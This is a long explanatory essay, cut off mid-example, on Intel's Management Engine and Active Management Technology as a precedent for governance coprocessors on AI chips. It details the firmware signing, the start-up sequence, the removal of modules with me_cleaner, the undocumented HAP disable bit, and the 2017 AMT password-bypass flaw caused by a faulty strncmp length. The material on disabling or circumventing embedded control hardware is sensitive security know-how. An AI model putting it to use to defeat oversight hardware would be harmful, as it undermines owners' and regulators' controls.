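# The Intel Management Engine and AMT as a precedent for governance coprocessors on AI chips

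## What the Management Engine and AMT are

The Intel Management Engine (ME) is a small second computer inside the chipsets that Intel makes for PCs. It has its own processor, memory and operating system, it runs only software that Intel has signed, and Intel offers owners no supported way to remove it. Some AI policy proposals would put a comparable processor on or beside the chips that train and run large AI models. Such a governance coprocessor would act for someone other than the chip's owner, such as a government, by checking, reporting or limiting how the owner uses the chip. Intel has shipped a privileged processor in ordinary PCs for almost two decades, which has produced a good deal of evidence about how well the design resists attackers and how owners respond to it. How much of that evidence applies to AI chips is an open question.

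The Management Engine is a processor and its software, and nearly every Intel PC has one. Active Management Technology (AMT), which people often confuse with the engine, is a remote-control service for company IT departments that runs on the engine in some business machines. In newer documents Intel calls the engine the Converged Security and Management Engine (CSME), but the older name is still widely used.

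### Some terms

Firmware is software that is stored in a chip, or in a flash memory chip beside it, and runs below the operating system. The best-known example is the BIOS, which the main processor runs before Windows or Linux. The Management Engine has its own firmware, stored in the same flash chip as the BIOS.

Manufacturers use code signing to control which firmware a device will run. The manufacturer computes a hash of the code (a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the code changes) and signs it with a private key. A device with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce one. If the device runs only firmware with a valid signature, whoever holds the private key, rather than the person who bought the device, decides what it runs.

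Intel's x86 processors run software at different privilege levels, called rings. Applications run in ring 3. The kernel, the core of the operating system, runs in ring 0 and can read or change anything in ring 3. Security researchers have informally extended the scale below zero. Ring −1 is the hypervisor, which runs several operating systems side by side, and ring −2 is System Management Mode, in which code from the BIOS briefly takes over the main processor. Invisible Things Lab gave the Management Engine the number −3 because it can keep working while the rest of the PC is asleep. The label is a bit misleading, since the engine is a separate processor with its own ring 0 and ring 3, but it correctly reflects the important fact that no software on the main processor, however privileged, supervises the engine.

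Out-of-band management means administering a computer over a channel that does not depend on its operating system. Ordinary remote-desktop software is in-band, so when Windows hangs, the remote desktop hangs with it.

### Where the engine sits and what it can reach

*Intel Converged Security and Management Engine (Intel CSME) Security* (Gehler, Hasarfaty and colleagues, 2022), written by Intel engineers, places the engine in the Platform Controller Hub (PCH), the chip that links the main processor to most other devices. The engine has a 32-bit processor derived from the old Intel 486, a cryptographic accelerator, a protected clock, and between 512 and 1,920 kilobytes of private memory. That is too little for all of the firmware, so the engine also uses part of the PC's main memory, between 8 and 32 megabytes on one generation. Intel's designers treat that memory as untrusted, and the engine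 encrypts whatever it puts there.

Accounts differ on how much of the rest of the PC the engine can reach. Gehler and colleagues write that it can access "a limited number of interfaces", such as the wired and wireless network. Outside researchers describe much wider access. Positive Technologies' *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode* concludes that the engine has access to almost all data on the computer, because the PCH carries almost all the traffic between the main processor and external devices. Rutkowska (2015), in *Intel x86 considered harmful*, writes that the engine can read and write any of the PC's main memory, and that even VT-d, the Intel feature that restricts which memory a device may access, does not constrain it. Years later, in Positive Technologies' *Last barrier destroyed*, a researcher who thinks well of Intel's design still describes the engine's access to memory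 as unrestricted.

These accounts differ less than they seem to, because Intel's engineers describe what the firmware needs for its intended jobs, while the researchers describe what the hardware would permit if somebody changed the firmware. The researchers' description is the relevant one for judging how much damage a compromised engine could do. Intel's own feature list supports it, at least on business machines, because AMT lets a remote administrator see the screen and use the keyboard and mouse. However, the engine has internal barriers. Each driver is supposed to reach only the device it manages, and one application cannot read another's memory, so a flaw in one module may not give an attacker access to everything.

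The engine can do all this while the PC is off because a desktop that is plugged in, or a laptop with a charged battery, still supplies a little power to parts of the board. According to Intel's developers guide, the engine uses some system memory while the PC is running and relies on its own private memory when the PC is asleep or off. On machines with AMT, a power setting described in *Quick Intel AMT Setup* determines whether the engine stays on in those states.

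### One start-up, in order

When somebody presses the power button, the Management Engine starts before the main processor does. Positive Technologies reconstructed the sequence in 2017 by taking apart version 11 of the firmware, and Intel's engineers have since described much the same sequence from the inside. Leaving out some detail that varies between generations, it runs like this:

1. The engine's processor begins with its boot ROM, code fixed in the silicon that no update can change. The ROM sets up the engine's hardware and derives a set of secret keys from a key, unique to each chip, that Intel burned in at the factory.

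2. The ROM copies the first piece of firmware from flash into the engine's private memory and checks Intel's signature on it. The public key arrives along with the firmware. The ROM contains only a hash of that key, which is enough to reject firmware that anyone else has signed. Intel keeps the private keys in a secured facility and makes new ones for each major generation.

3. A loader called the ROM Boot Extension takes over. Intel can update this part. It loads a patch into the power-management controller, without which the PC cannot boot, and then it checks and starts the engine's kernel.

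4. The kernel creates its first process, the "bring-up" module or BUP. BUP configures the clocks that pace the other components, initializes a feature called Boot Guard (explained below), and waits for the power-management controller to confirm that the main processor has started.

5. The main processor is now running the BIOS, which gets the main memory working, reserves the engine's slice of it, and sends the engine a message that the memory is ready.

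6. BUP starts the rest of the engine's software from a signed list, beginning with drivers and the file system and ending with applications such as AMT. The two computers then run side by side. (An undocumented setting, the HAP bit, makes BUP stop at this step.)

This order explains why nobody can simply delete the engine's firmware. The main processor depends on clocks and power management that the engine has to set up first, and BUP also handles the press of the power button. In 2015 Rutkowska thought that a PC with its engine firmware wiped would shut down, but she noted that she had found no official Intel statement or experiment to confirm it. Two years later Positive Technologies examined the code and concluded that chipsets from Intel's 100 series onward physically cannot start without valid engine firmware.

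PCs booted for decades without a remote-management processor. Intel PCs now need one because Intel gave start-up jobs to the processor that also hosts remote management and copy protection. An owner who objects to the remote management therefore cannot remove the processor without also removing the start-up code.

### From ARC to x86

Intel's documents show that it first deployed the engine before 2008, the year many accounts give. In a quick reference guide to AMT for a desktop board with its Q965 chipset, Intel (2006) already promised access to a machine that was turned off or had a crashed hard drive or a locked operating system. Gehler and colleagues date a feature of the engine's *fifth* version to 2008, which is also consistent with several earlier versions before that year. The first release of AMT ran on a network controller rather than in the chipset. From about 2008, Intel built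 the engine into nearly every chipset, whether or not the machine offered AMT.

According to Rutkowska, Intel originally created the engine for AMT, which was also its first application. The early engines were in the memory controller hub, the chip that then connected the processor to main memory. Intel moved the engine to the PCH in version 6. All of these versions used ARC processor cores and ran ThreadX, a compact operating system for embedded devices.

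Version 11, which arrived with Skylake processors in 2015, replaced nearly all of this. Intel switched to an x86 core with the 486 instruction set plus some additions from the Pentium, and built the new system software on MINIX, a small operating system first written for teaching. Positive Technologies count three such cores in the redesigned PCH. One runs the Management Engine and is always on, another handles sensors, and Intel enables the third, the Innovation Engine, on some models.

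Intel kept MINIX's microkernel design. Only the kernel runs in the engine's ring 0, and it does as little as possible, while drivers, services and applications run in ring 3. In version 12, Intel restricted privileges further, so BUP can no longer create other processes or access the engine's root keys. The change to x86 also made the firmware easier for outsiders to study, which Intel presumably did not want. Few of them had known the instruction set of the earlier ARC firmware, and excellent analysis tools already existed for x86.

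### The jobs Intel has given it

*Behind the Scenes of Intel Security and Manageability Engine* (Hasarfaty and Moyal, 2019), presented at the Black Hat security conference, divides the engine's work into platform start-up, remote management and security. The security functions came later than AMT and have grown in number. They are also the closest to what a governance coprocessor would do.

Boot Guard protects the BIOS from tampering. During production, the PC manufacturer burns a hash of its own public key, along with a policy, into one-time fuses in the PCH. Intel-signed code then checks the first block of the BIOS each time the PC starts. Rutkowska describes two modes, which manufacturers can combine. In measured mode, the PC records a hash of that block so that later software can check what ran. In verified mode, the PC refuses to run the block unless it has the manufacturer's signature.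 Verified mode stops an attacker who has rewritten the flash chip, even by opening the case, but it also stops an owner from installing a different BIOS. The fuses are reportedly irreversible.

The engine can also act as a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a component that stores keys and records hashes of the software that runs at start-up. Some PCs have a separate chip for this, but Intel's Platform Trust Technology does it in firmware on the engine. A common use is disk encryption, where the TPM releases the disk's key only if the recorded hashes match the expected ones.

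Intel also added copy protection to the engine. Film studios and streaming services want assurance that a PC's owner can't copy the films it plays, so the engine holds the decryption keys and handles the licenses out of the owner's reach. Rutkowska lists this function, the Protected Audio and Video Path, among the applications that followed AMT. For some years Intel also sold an anti-theft service that could lock a stolen laptop, but discontinued it in 2015.

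A streaming service needs to know that it is dealing with a genuine engine, not software imitating one. The engine proves that it is genuine by attestation, a cryptographically signed statement about a device's identity or the software it runs. Intel's first scheme, Enhanced Privacy ID, gave each chip its own private key but assigned one public key to a whole group of chips, so a service could confirm that a genuine chip had signed without learning which one. From version 15 of the engine, the boot ROM instead acts as a certificate authority and issues credentials to the firmware above it.

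Intel also planned for the possibility that these credentials would fail. If someone breaks the engine's core software, Intel can publish new firmware, issue new keys and revoke the old ones. Gehler and colleagues write that content providers can then stop streaming to PCs that have not installed the update. The engine therefore already does one job for an outside party whose interests may conflict with the owner's, and that party can withhold something the owner wants. This is a modest governance mechanism for protecting films.

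Intel justifies the engine mainly by its isolation. Malware that takes over Windows can do anything Windows can, so keys and checks that must survive such an attack have to be kept where Windows cannot reach them. The engine also works when the operating system has crashed or the PC is off, which no program on the main processor can do. Gehler and colleagues also list many precautions, including outside audits, third-party code reviews, a bug bounty and, on recent chips, a detector for attackers who disturb the voltage or clock.

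The same engineers concede that "it is quite difficult, if not impossible, to avoid bugs in code." Given that difficulty, Rutkowska finds it unconvincing, even arrogant, for Intel to expect a closed platform that others cannot review to be much more secure than open ones. She also worries that if every sensitive task moves into the engine, Windows and Linux will only draw windows and manage devices while the real work happens out of sight.

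The isolation argument seems to be a good reason to keep keys on a separate processor, but it is a much weaker reason to run a networked remote-control service on that same processor. Intel addresses this weakness with the internal walls described above, which are only as good as the firmware that enforces them.

### What AMT lets an administrator do

Most Intel PCs have the Management Engine but not AMT. According to Gehler and colleagues, Intel does not support AMT on consumer models, low-power Atom platforms or servers. Business PCs with AMT usually carry the vPro brand, and a machine without that brand may well lack AMT but still has a Management Engine. Intel (2021) describes vPro as a marketing term covering AMT and several unrelated technologies.

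AMT serves an ordinary need. A company with thousands of PCs spread over many offices will always have some that do not start, and sending a technician to each one is slow and expensive. With AMT an administrator can do most of the visit from a desk:

- turn the PC on or off, or restart it from a disk image elsewhere on the network;
- see the screen and use the keyboard and mouse, including before the operating system has loaded;
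- read the hardware inventory and event log of a machine that is switched off;
- filter the network traffic of a PC that seems to have an infection;
- since release 11, securely erase the main disk.

A PC outside the company's network can also open a connection back to the administrators. In a white paper on vPro, Intel singles out machines with no one nearby to help, such as shop tills, kiosks and cash machines. Anyone who gains an administrator's access to AMT gets the same capabilities, which operate beneath whatever security software the PC is running.

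None of this works until someone provisions AMT by giving it a password and making it listen on the network. In the manual method Intel describes for release 11, a technician presses a key combination during start-up, typically Ctrl+P, and enters the default password, "admin". The technician must replace this with a strong password of at least eight characters before continuing. The technician then activates network access, names the machine, and decides when the person using the PC must give consent. By default, consent is required only for remote control of the screen, keyboard and mouse, but the technician can require it for everything or switch it off. *Quick Intel AMT Setup* warns that the setup menu assumes an American keyboard, so a password typed there on a French keyboard may not match the same keystrokes in a browser later.

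Setting up every PC in person defeats much of the purpose of remote management, so Intel offers ways to provision AMT over the network. These originally required either a secret key shared in advance or a server certificate that traced back to a recognized issuer, plus an IT department able to maintain the system. Intel later added a simpler method, in which software on the PC itself does the set-up. Because this method requires less proof of authority, it puts AMT in Client Control Mode, where network filtering is unavailable and taking over the screen or redirecting the disk requires the user's consent. The consent requirement is hard to meet on a cash machine, which has no regular user. Manual and remote provisioning put AMT in Admin Control Mode, which has none of these limits.

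Encryption of management traffic was optional until recently. When release 11 was set up manually, encryption was off by default and AMT's built-in web page was on. According to *Manageability Ports*, a page in Intel's reference guide, AMT stopped accepting remote unencrypted connections with engine version 16.1, and all unencrypted connections from version 19, on the Arrow Lake platform.

### Whose network address AMT uses

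Intel's documentation shows that AMT normally shares the PC's network address but can have its own in some configurations. Published descriptions contradict each other on this point.

Most PCs get their address from a server on the local network, through a protocol called DHCP. AMT uses the same address, which it learns either by watching the PC's exchange with the server or, from release 7.0, through a small Intel service running on the PC. An Intel support technician explained on the company's forum that a machine doesn't need two addresses, because the operating system controls the network information while it is running and AMT takes over when it is not.

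AMT and the PC can have separate network addresses when an administrator assigns fixed ones by hand, which AMT allows only on wired connections. In early versions, AMT needed a second hardware address before it could use a fixed network address, according to Dell's guide to its OptiPlex 755 desktop, and Intel's early instructions also called for a separate computer name. These requirements are probably the source of the belief that AMT always has a separate address. Since release 7.0, AMT can also share the PC's fixed address, though an Intel employee confirmed to a customer that the two can still differ if both are fixed. According to Intel's *Set IPv4 DHCP and Static IP Address Modes*, an administrator who switches AMT from a fixed to an automatic address without renewing the PC's own may also end up with one address for each. Intel (2021) notes that AMT's wireless interface is off until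 someone configures it and has to use the PC's address.

Because AMT and the PC share an address, the port number distinguishes AMT's messages from the PC's. A port number is the part of a message's address that identifies a service on a machine, and AMT has a handful reserved, mainly 16992 to 16995. On a wired connection, messages to AMT's open ports go straight to the engine without reaching the operating system, so a firewall running on the PC cannot block them. On wireless, the messages first reach the PC's own driver, which passes them on. Port 16992, used for ordinary unencrypted management, is open to the network only during or after AMT's configuration. A company that wants to keep strangers away from AMT on its wired machines has to filter those ports elsewhere on the network or leave AMT unconfigured.

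## What researchers found in the firmware, and the undocumented switch

The Management Engine's firmware has never been hard to obtain. It is in the same flash chip as the BIOS, where anyone with an external reader can copy it, and PC makers distribute it in updates. Intel's signature prevents outsiders from changing the code but does not hide it. Outsiders still could not read the most important parts of version 11 until 2017, when Dmitry Sklyarov, Mark Ermolov and Maxim Goryachy of Positive Technologies recovered the secret tables Intel had used to compress them. The three could then work out that an undocumented setting in Intel's configuration files halts most of the engine soon after start-up.

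### Code compressed with secret tables

Huffman coding shrinks a file by giving common values short codes and rare values long ones. If a table assigns 0 to A, 10 to B and 11 to C, the bits 01011 mean ABC. Without the table, a reader can't tell what any code stands for, or even where one code ends and the next begins. Programs that use Huffman coding usually store the table in the compressed file, but Intel built its tables into the hardware. Intel may only have wanted to save space in flash, but as a result, outsiders who had a copy of the firmware still lacked the tables needed to decode it.

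Intel compressed many modules with LZMA, a common format that free tools can open. *Intel ME* (Goryachy, Ermolov and Sklyarov, 2017) lists the modules that Intel always compressed with Huffman codes, including the kernel, BUP, the shared system library, the loader that runs straight after the boot ROM, and AMT itself. An outsider could therefore open many of the drivers and applications, but not the code that starts and controls them.

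Igor Skochinsky, a developer at Hex-Rays, a maker of widely used tools for analyzing compiled programs, had run into the same problem on the older ARC versions. He could not read the kernel because he had not figured out its Huffman compression (Skochinsky 2012), and two years later he still could not read either the kernel or BUP (Skochinsky 2014). Other researchers later rebuilt the tables for versions 6 to 10 and published a tool that used them, but version 11 had different tables. In March 2017, Goryachy and colleagues marked the version 11 tables as unknown and listed winning the "battle with the Huffman compression" among their plans.

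By mid-July the team had released an unpacking tool, according to *Intel ME The Way of the Static Analysis* (Shawn, 2017), a post to the mailing list of coreboot, an open-source replacement for the BIOS. The tool could open some of the Huffman modules in version 11, Evdokimov told the Black Hat conference that summer in *Intel AMT Stealth Breakthrough* (2017). By late August the team had analyzed the main part of BUP. Early the next year, *Inside Intel Management Engine* (Goryachy and Ermolov, 2018) listed the complete Huffman code for version 11 among its results.

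*Recovering Huffman tables in Intel ME 11.x*, a December 2017 article listed among the team's publications in Ermolov, Goryachy and Sklyarov (2018), explains the method. The team's March talk had already described some of the material that probably helped. Intel's firmware for low-power Atom chips had its own versions of the kernel, BUP and the system library, which Intel compressed only with LZMA. In its server firmware, Intel used Huffman codes for 35 of 36 modules. A researcher who has closely related programs in both readable and coded form can match them and work out what many of the codes mean. Intel also stored a hash of the uncompressed code with each Huffman module, so the researcher can confirm that a decoded module is exactly correct.

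Unpacking a module yields only machine code, without the programmers' comments or most of the names they used. The move to x86 made this code easier to study because x86 has better analysis tools. Intel's choice of operating system also helped. In the engine's file-system module, Goryachy and colleagues found error messages and source file names from MINIX 3, whose source code is public, so they could compare parts of Intel's code with a commented original. Early builds of version 11 also contained more debugging messages than later ones, and such messages often show what code is for.

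### Some corrections from the code

Reading the firmware confirmed some popular beliefs about the engine and weakened others. In *Intel ME*, presented at a hacker conference in December 2017, Skochinsky and Corna reviewed a series of these beliefs and warned that their own conclusions might turn out wrong.

Skochinsky and Corna agreed that the engine can read and write the PC's main memory, but said that hardware blocks some sensitive regions, including those that VT-d protects, though Rutkowska had written two years earlier that VT-d does not constrain the engine. As far as they knew, the engine cannot directly access most of the PC's other hardware and needs the PC's own firmware or drivers to reach it. On some machines, the engine also shuts down after a timeout when the PC is off.

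The belief that a PC could be locked over the air was once true. Engine versions 4.1 to 9 could contain Intel's anti-theft module, and from version 7 the module could receive a lock command over a mobile network. The command worked only if Intel had signed it and the owner had enrolled the PC and kept up a subscription. Intel removed the module in version 10. For several years, Intel shipped a processor that could disable its host computer on a signed remote command, which is close to what some people now propose for AI chips.

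According to the March talk, the main firmware partitions in one release of version 11.6 held about 1,900 kilobytes of code without AMT and almost 4,000 with it. A PC without AMT therefore has much less code for an attacker to exploit, but still a substantial amount.

### Deleting the firmware piece by piece

Some owners had started removing the firmware before anyone could read all of it. On versions 1 to 5, an owner could easily disable the engine with a couple of settings in the flash chip and erase its firmware entirely. From version 6, introduced around 2009, a PC without valid engine firmware would start normally and then shut down after about 30 minutes.

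A contributor to the coreboot mailing list wrote that the delay gives a technician time to repair the machine. Corna, in *me_cleaner*, guesses that Intel wanted to enforce its anti-theft policies, because a thief could otherwise remove the lock by erasing the firmware. According to Positive Technologies, the engine enters a recovery mode after certain failures and can operate in that mode only for a limited time. Both suggested motives are compatible with that mechanism.

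In September 2016 Trammell Hudson, who was experimenting with coreboot on a ThinkPad X230 laptop, erased only the first four kilobytes of the engine's firmware. The laptop started and was still running hours later. In the thread *Experiments with disabling the ME on Sandybridge x230*, Minnich (2016) replied that he had "no idea that would work" and guessed correctly that a small start-up portion of the firmware was still running. Over the next week, Hudson (2016) reported in the same thread that he had reduced the firmware to a single partition, and then to five modules within it.

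Nicola Corna, an electronics student in Milan, read the thread and tried the same thing with Federico Izzo on three older ThinkPads. Corna (2016) reported in *More experiments with disabling the ME* that two of them ran without the 30-minute shutdown when only that one partition was left. Corna wrote a script to avoid editing the firmware by hand, and it became me_cleaner.

The method works because of how Intel arranged its signatures. Intel signs each partition separately, but the table that lists the partitions has only a checksum, which anyone can recalculate. Within a partition, the signature covers a list of hashes, one for each module. An altered module no longer matches its hash, but deleting a module leaves the list's signature valid and causes a problem only if the engine needs that module. Owners can therefore remove code from the engine but cannot add any.

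Corna kept deleting modules to see which ones the PC needed. On versions 6 to 10, it needed two modules, BUP and ROMP, which seems to hold settings for BUP. BUP has to stay because it turns off the 30-minute timer. Corna then moved the remaining pieces together to free the space between them, which took many attempts and left some laptops unable to start. The firmware image shrank from 5 megabytes to 84 kilobytes, which other accounts round to 90.

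Version 11 was harder to shrink. When Positive Technologies wrote about the work in August 2017, nobody had reduced a version 11 image below about 650 kilobytes. Many accounts still repeat that figure, although it was soon out of date. While the company was preparing its article, me_cleaner's developers found that version 11 needs only four modules: a loader (RBE), the kernel, the system library (SYSLIB) and BUP. By December, Skochinsky and Corna had a working image of 330 kilobytes, and Corna later put the minimum at roughly 300.

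Positive Technologies investigated why the reduced version 11 firmware settled into a quiet state instead of failing, and found that this was partly an accident. The deleted material included a settings file, and one of its settings apparently kept BUP from temporarily disabling the engine. When BUP could not read the file, the setting kept its default value of zero, which caused BUP to switch the engine off. This did not happen with the server firmware, where the value was always one, or with the firmware for some low-power chips, which ignored the setting.

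Deleting the modules disables AMT, protected video playback and the engine's built-in TPM, and on some machines it also breaks overclocking. Some PCs start more slowly or display warnings, some restore the deleted firmware automatically, and a few do not start at all. Dasharo, an open firmware project for PCs, also reports occasional power management problems and advises against using the method in production without extensive testing.

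### The field called "reserve_hap"

Intel lets PC makers choose some of the engine's settings and gives them programs for building the flash image. It does not give these programs to the public, but copies are easy to find online. The Positive Technologies team extracted many configuration files from the programs. These files describe the firmware's structure and the meaning of many settings. One field was named "reserve_hap", and a comment beside it read "High Assurance Platform (HAP) enable".

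In March, Goryachy and colleagues had already listed HAP among the start-up modes that the firmware recognizes, next to modes for recovery and updates. The team now learned from a web search that HAP stood for High Assurance Platform. This was a program for building trusted computers, and it was linked to the US National Security Agency (NSA).

The researchers set the bit on a test machine. The PC started, and Intel's diagnostic tool reported that the engine was in "Alt Disable Mode". The engine did not respond to commands or to requests from the operating system.

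This was weak evidence, since software can report that it is off and ignore requests while still running. The team therefore looked for the cause in BUP, the module that sets the status. The HAP bit affects BUP's start-up sequence at two points. At the beginning, BUP gets the reason for the start-up from the power-management controller and determines which mode applies. HAP is one of several modes in which the engine's main functions stay off. BUP then initializes the hardware as usual, including Boot Guard, until the BIOS reports that the main memory is ready. In normal mode, BUP then starts the rest of the engine's software from the signed list, which had 57 entries in one build. In HAP mode, it instead enters a loop that it leaves only when the power-management controller sends it a message, such as a request to restart or shut down the PC.

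In HAP mode, the engine does everything the main processor needs to start, then stops before loading AMT or any other application. The researchers checked this by deleting some critical modules and setting the bit. The engine did not crash, though it presumably would have if it had tried to load the missing modules.

Skochinsky then found a similar bit, which he and Corna call AltMeDisable, in the older firmware of versions 6 to 10, so Intel had built such a switch into the engine well before version 11. me_cleaner's developers soon added support for both bits. Corna (2018), in *HAP AltMeDisable bit*, writes that setting the bit and deleting modules achieve the same result, because both stop the engine after it has initialized the hardware. However, many BIOSes handle the bit better, because an engine with missing modules reports a damaged image, while an engine with the bit set reports that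 it is disabled and has no error.

### What "disabled" leaves running

When the HAP bit is on, five pieces of Intel's code still run at every start: the boot ROM, RBE, KERNEL, SYSLIB and BUP. The engine also stays powered afterwards, because BUP must keep looping to handle a restart. When the discovery came up on the coreboot mailing list, Timothy Pearson of Raptor Engineering objected that the engine was "limited but NOT disabled" and that attackers could still exploit what remained. Others on the list preferred "disabled", arguing that the engine no longer does anything useful after start-up.

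According to Positive Technologies, the switch protects against flaws in every module except the five that still run, so "mostly halted" describes the engine more accurately than "disabled". The switch stops AMT and most of the rest of the firmware, including everything that communicates over a network, which is a real benefit. The remaining code is small, but it runs first and with the highest privileges, and within months the same team announced a serious flaw in BUP that the switch does not protect against.

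The researchers were also "quite sure" that the engine cannot leave HAP mode by itself. They searched RBE, KERNEL and SYSLIB and found no code that could take it out of the loop. They could not read the boot ROM at the time, but a few pre-release firmware images from 2014 and 2015 contained a section called ROM Bypass, which appeared to duplicate what the ROM does. They found no such code there either.

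This argument is fairly strong, because the code is small and the researchers had examined the loop itself. Its weakest part was the assumption that the ROM in finished chips matches the pre-release copy. A few months later Goryachy and Ermolov extracted the real ROM, so researchers no longer had to rely on the copy, at least for that generation.

The HAP bit is in a part of the flash chip called the descriptor, and Positive Technologies noted that anybody with write access to the descriptor can set it. Manufacturers had left the descriptor writable by mistake on many motherboards. An intruder with the same access could presumably clear the bit, so that the engine would start normally at the next restart. An owner who relies on the switch therefore also needs to lock the descriptor.

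In HAP mode, BUP also sets an extra bit in the policy of Boot Guard, which checks the signature on the BIOS. The researchers could not find out what that bit controls, and in January 2018 Corna still described its effect as unknown. It might relax the check, in which case an owner who turns off the engine would also lose some protection against a tampered BIOS, or it might make the check stricter, which would make the switch more useful to a security-conscious buyer than it appears.

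### Intel's explanation

Positive Technologies told Intel what it had found before publishing, and Intel confirmed the connection with the NSA's program. Intel wrote that PC makers had requested the changes to support a customer's evaluation of the program. It said the changes had gone through only "a limited validation cycle" and "are not an officially supported configuration". Intel gave the same statement to the press, The Register reported in *Intel ME controller chip has secret kill switch*.

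Intel had tested the setting less than its normal features, did not promise that it would work, and would not help an owner whose PC failed because of it. Intel had also not told ordinary owners that the setting existed, although the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had publicly asked three months earlier for a way to disable the engine.

Commentators drew opposite conclusions from the NSA connection. Positive Technologies thought the switch met a typical requirement of government agencies, which want fewer ways for data to leak. Dasharo goes further in its documentation, concluding that even the US government does not entirely trust the engine. Skochinsky used the switch as evidence against the theory that the engine is an NSA backdoor, asking why a government that controlled Intel would request a way to turn the engine off.

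None of these inferences is very secure. An agency that suspected a backdoor would want such a switch, but an agency that had a backdoor might also want one for its own computers, as might an agency that removes every feature it does not need. Intel's statement does show that a government program could get, through PC makers, an off switch that other customers were not offered. Designers of a governance coprocessor for AI chips would have to decide whether to allow similar exemptions.

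### Computers sold with the engine halted

Within a few months, several companies were selling the switch as a feature. Purism, which makes Linux laptops for privacy-conscious buyers, had announced in March 2017 that it was erasing most of the engine's code. In October it said that new batches of its Librem laptops would also have the HAP bit set. System76, another maker of Linux computers, announced in November that it would use the bit on its new and recent machines. The German company Tuxedo Computers followed in March 2018 with a BIOS option.

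In December 2017, Dell's website listed some laptops with the option "Intel vPro - ME Inoperable, Custom Order" for an extra fee. Dell told reporters that the option had appeared on the site by mistake and that it had offered such machines for some time. Only military, government and intelligence customers could order them. Dell has not explained how it makes the engine inoperable.

Buyers who see an option to disable the engine may be getting any of three things, which Dasharo distinguishes:

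| Method | Who acts | Engine firmware left in flash | What the engine does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code removal | The owner or PC maker deletes modules | Only what start-up needs | Initializes the hardware, then stops with an error |
| HAP or AltMeDisable bit | The owner or PC maker sets one bit | All of it, unless somebody also deletes modules | Initializes the hardware, then halts |
| Soft disabling | The BIOS sends the engine a message | All of it | Stays disabled until the BIOS sends the opposite message |

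According to Dasharo, a BIOS option labeled "Disable ME" usually does the third of these, as do the options Dell and others offer when selling some laptops. This is probably the easiest method for a PC maker to support, but the owner has to trust the BIOS not to send a message re-enabling the ME.

Code can no longer be removed on later chips. Users in *ME_Cleaner and new CPUs*, a discussion on Purism's forum, say that nobody can remove modules from any version after 11, and that Purism's Librem 14 laptop, which has a 10th-generation processor, relies on the HAP bit alone. A user in another discussion there, *Any use of ME-Cleaner on i9 14th gen CPUs*, says the same about recent generations. The 30-minute grace period is also gone, according to Dasharo.

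The bit itself lasted longer, but its position varies between chipset models, so a tool written for one model may set the wrong bit on another. Daniel Maslowski, replying in *A simple question about the me_cleaner* (2025), pointed out that the original me_cleaner had last been updated seven years earlier and supports only some older chipsets. Other programmers have continued the work in their own copies. One on GitHub, updated in March 2026, sets the bit on 8th- to 14th-generation Intel processors, with engine versions 12 to 18.

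The switch therefore probably still works on many PCs in use in 2026. Whether it works on the chipsets Intel introduced in 2025 and 2026 is less certain. The Arrow Lake platform, launched in late 2024, already has engine version 19, which is beyond that tool's range. Intel never promised to keep the setting, and from Arrow Lake onward it has changed how the engine takes part in start-up. A buyer of a new PC would need the manufacturer to confirm that the switch works on that model.

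### What reading the firmware can establish

Skochinsky and Corna disagree with the many critics who say that nobody can audit the engine because Intel does not publish its source code. They argue that compiled code is in some ways better evidence, because it is what the chip executes, while source code only records what the programmers thought it would execute. An analyst working from compiled code loses the names and comments, though these can be misleading. The main disadvantage is that the work takes a very long time.

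The results up to 2017 support them. Skochinsky and Corna point out that researchers had found every publicly known flaw in the engine and AMT without source code. One researcher had watched AMT's network traffic and tried the set-up procedures that Intel described, while others had analyzed the compiled firmware. Researchers also discovered the HAP bit without source code. Others can check a report that a piece of code is present, because everyone can get the same firmware. Corna deleted modules and the Positive Technologies team read the code, and both identified the same four essential modules in version 11.

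Showing that the engine has no backdoor is much harder than showing that it has one. The Positive Technologies team wanted to know, among other things, whether the engine contains a backdoor, and it reported flaws and an undocumented switch. The team would have had a good chance of finding an obvious hidden login in the firmware, but there were several places where a backdoor could be that it could examine only partly or not at all.

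Researchers have not read all of the code. In version 11.6, Intel both compressed and encrypted the module for protected video. Each new generation also brings new firmware, so someone who has read version 11 thoroughly still knows little about version 18. The team continued for a while, and Sklyarov published scripts for unpacking version 12 in *Intel ME 12.x Firmware Images Unpacker*, but each release adds more code to check.

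The boot ROM is not in the flash chip. Goryachy and Ermolov could extract it only after they had used the flaw in BUP to switch on the chip's debugging features without Intel's keys. An outside audit of the ROM thus depended on a security failure that Intel has since tried to fix. Positive Technologies later found a flaw in the ROM, described in *Unfixable vulnerability in Intel chipsets threatens users and content rightsholders*, that no firmware update can repair.

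Silicon is the hardest part to check. Firmware controls a chip by writing values to registers, and an analyst can see which value the code writes but not necessarily what the circuit does with it. With Boot Guard, the researchers found the instruction that sets the extra bit but could not tell what the bit does. A circuit that responded to a secret signal independently of the firmware would leave no trace in the code. Somebody would have to examine the chip itself or Intel's design files to rule out such a circuit.

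## The AMT login flaw of May 2017

On May 1, 2017, Intel announced that an attacker could take control of AMT without knowing its password. One wrong value in one line of code caused the flaw, which Intel (2017) rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. It is usually called CVE-2017-5689, its number in the public catalog of known security flaws. Threatpost reported that Maksim Malyutin, a researcher at the security company Embedi, found it in mid-February by examining AMT's compiled code, and that Embedi told Intel on March 3.

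### How the login should work

AMT contains a small web server, through which an administrator can manage the PC from a browser. Its "admin" account is present by default and always uses a method called digest authentication, which lets people prove that they know a password without sending it over the network. Ververis (2010), in *Security Evaluation of Intel's Active Management Technology*, describes the steps:

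1. The browser asks AMT for a page. AMT refuses and replies with a challenge, which includes a nonce, a value generated for that login.
2. The browser combines the username, the password, the nonce and a few other values, computes a hash of them, and sends the hash as its answer.
3. AMT does the same calculation with its own stored record of the password. If the two hashes match, it lets the user in.

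The calculation uses MD5, an old hash function whose output is 32 characters long. It has three parts, with colons joining the items:

- A1 = MD5(username : realm : password)
- A2 = MD5(method : address)
- answer = MD5(A1 : nonce : counter : client nonce : protection type : A2)

The realm is a label that AMT sends with its challenge. The method and address describe the browser's request for a page, and the counter and client nonce are values the browser adds. An eavesdropper can see everything here except the password, which is needed to compute the right answer to a new nonce.

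### One wrong length

The error was in step 3. *Silent Bob is Silent* (Embedi, 2017) gives the faulty comparison as `strncmp(computed_response, user_response, response_length)`. The standard C function `strncmp` compares two pieces of text up to a given number of characters and returns zero if it finds no difference. That number should have been the length of the answer AMT had computed, which is always 32, but Intel's code used the length of the answer the client had sent.

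Suppose hashes were four characters long and the correct answer was 7c4e. Someone who types the wrong password might send 91b0. That answer has four characters, so AMT compares four, finds that the first ones differ, and refuses the login.

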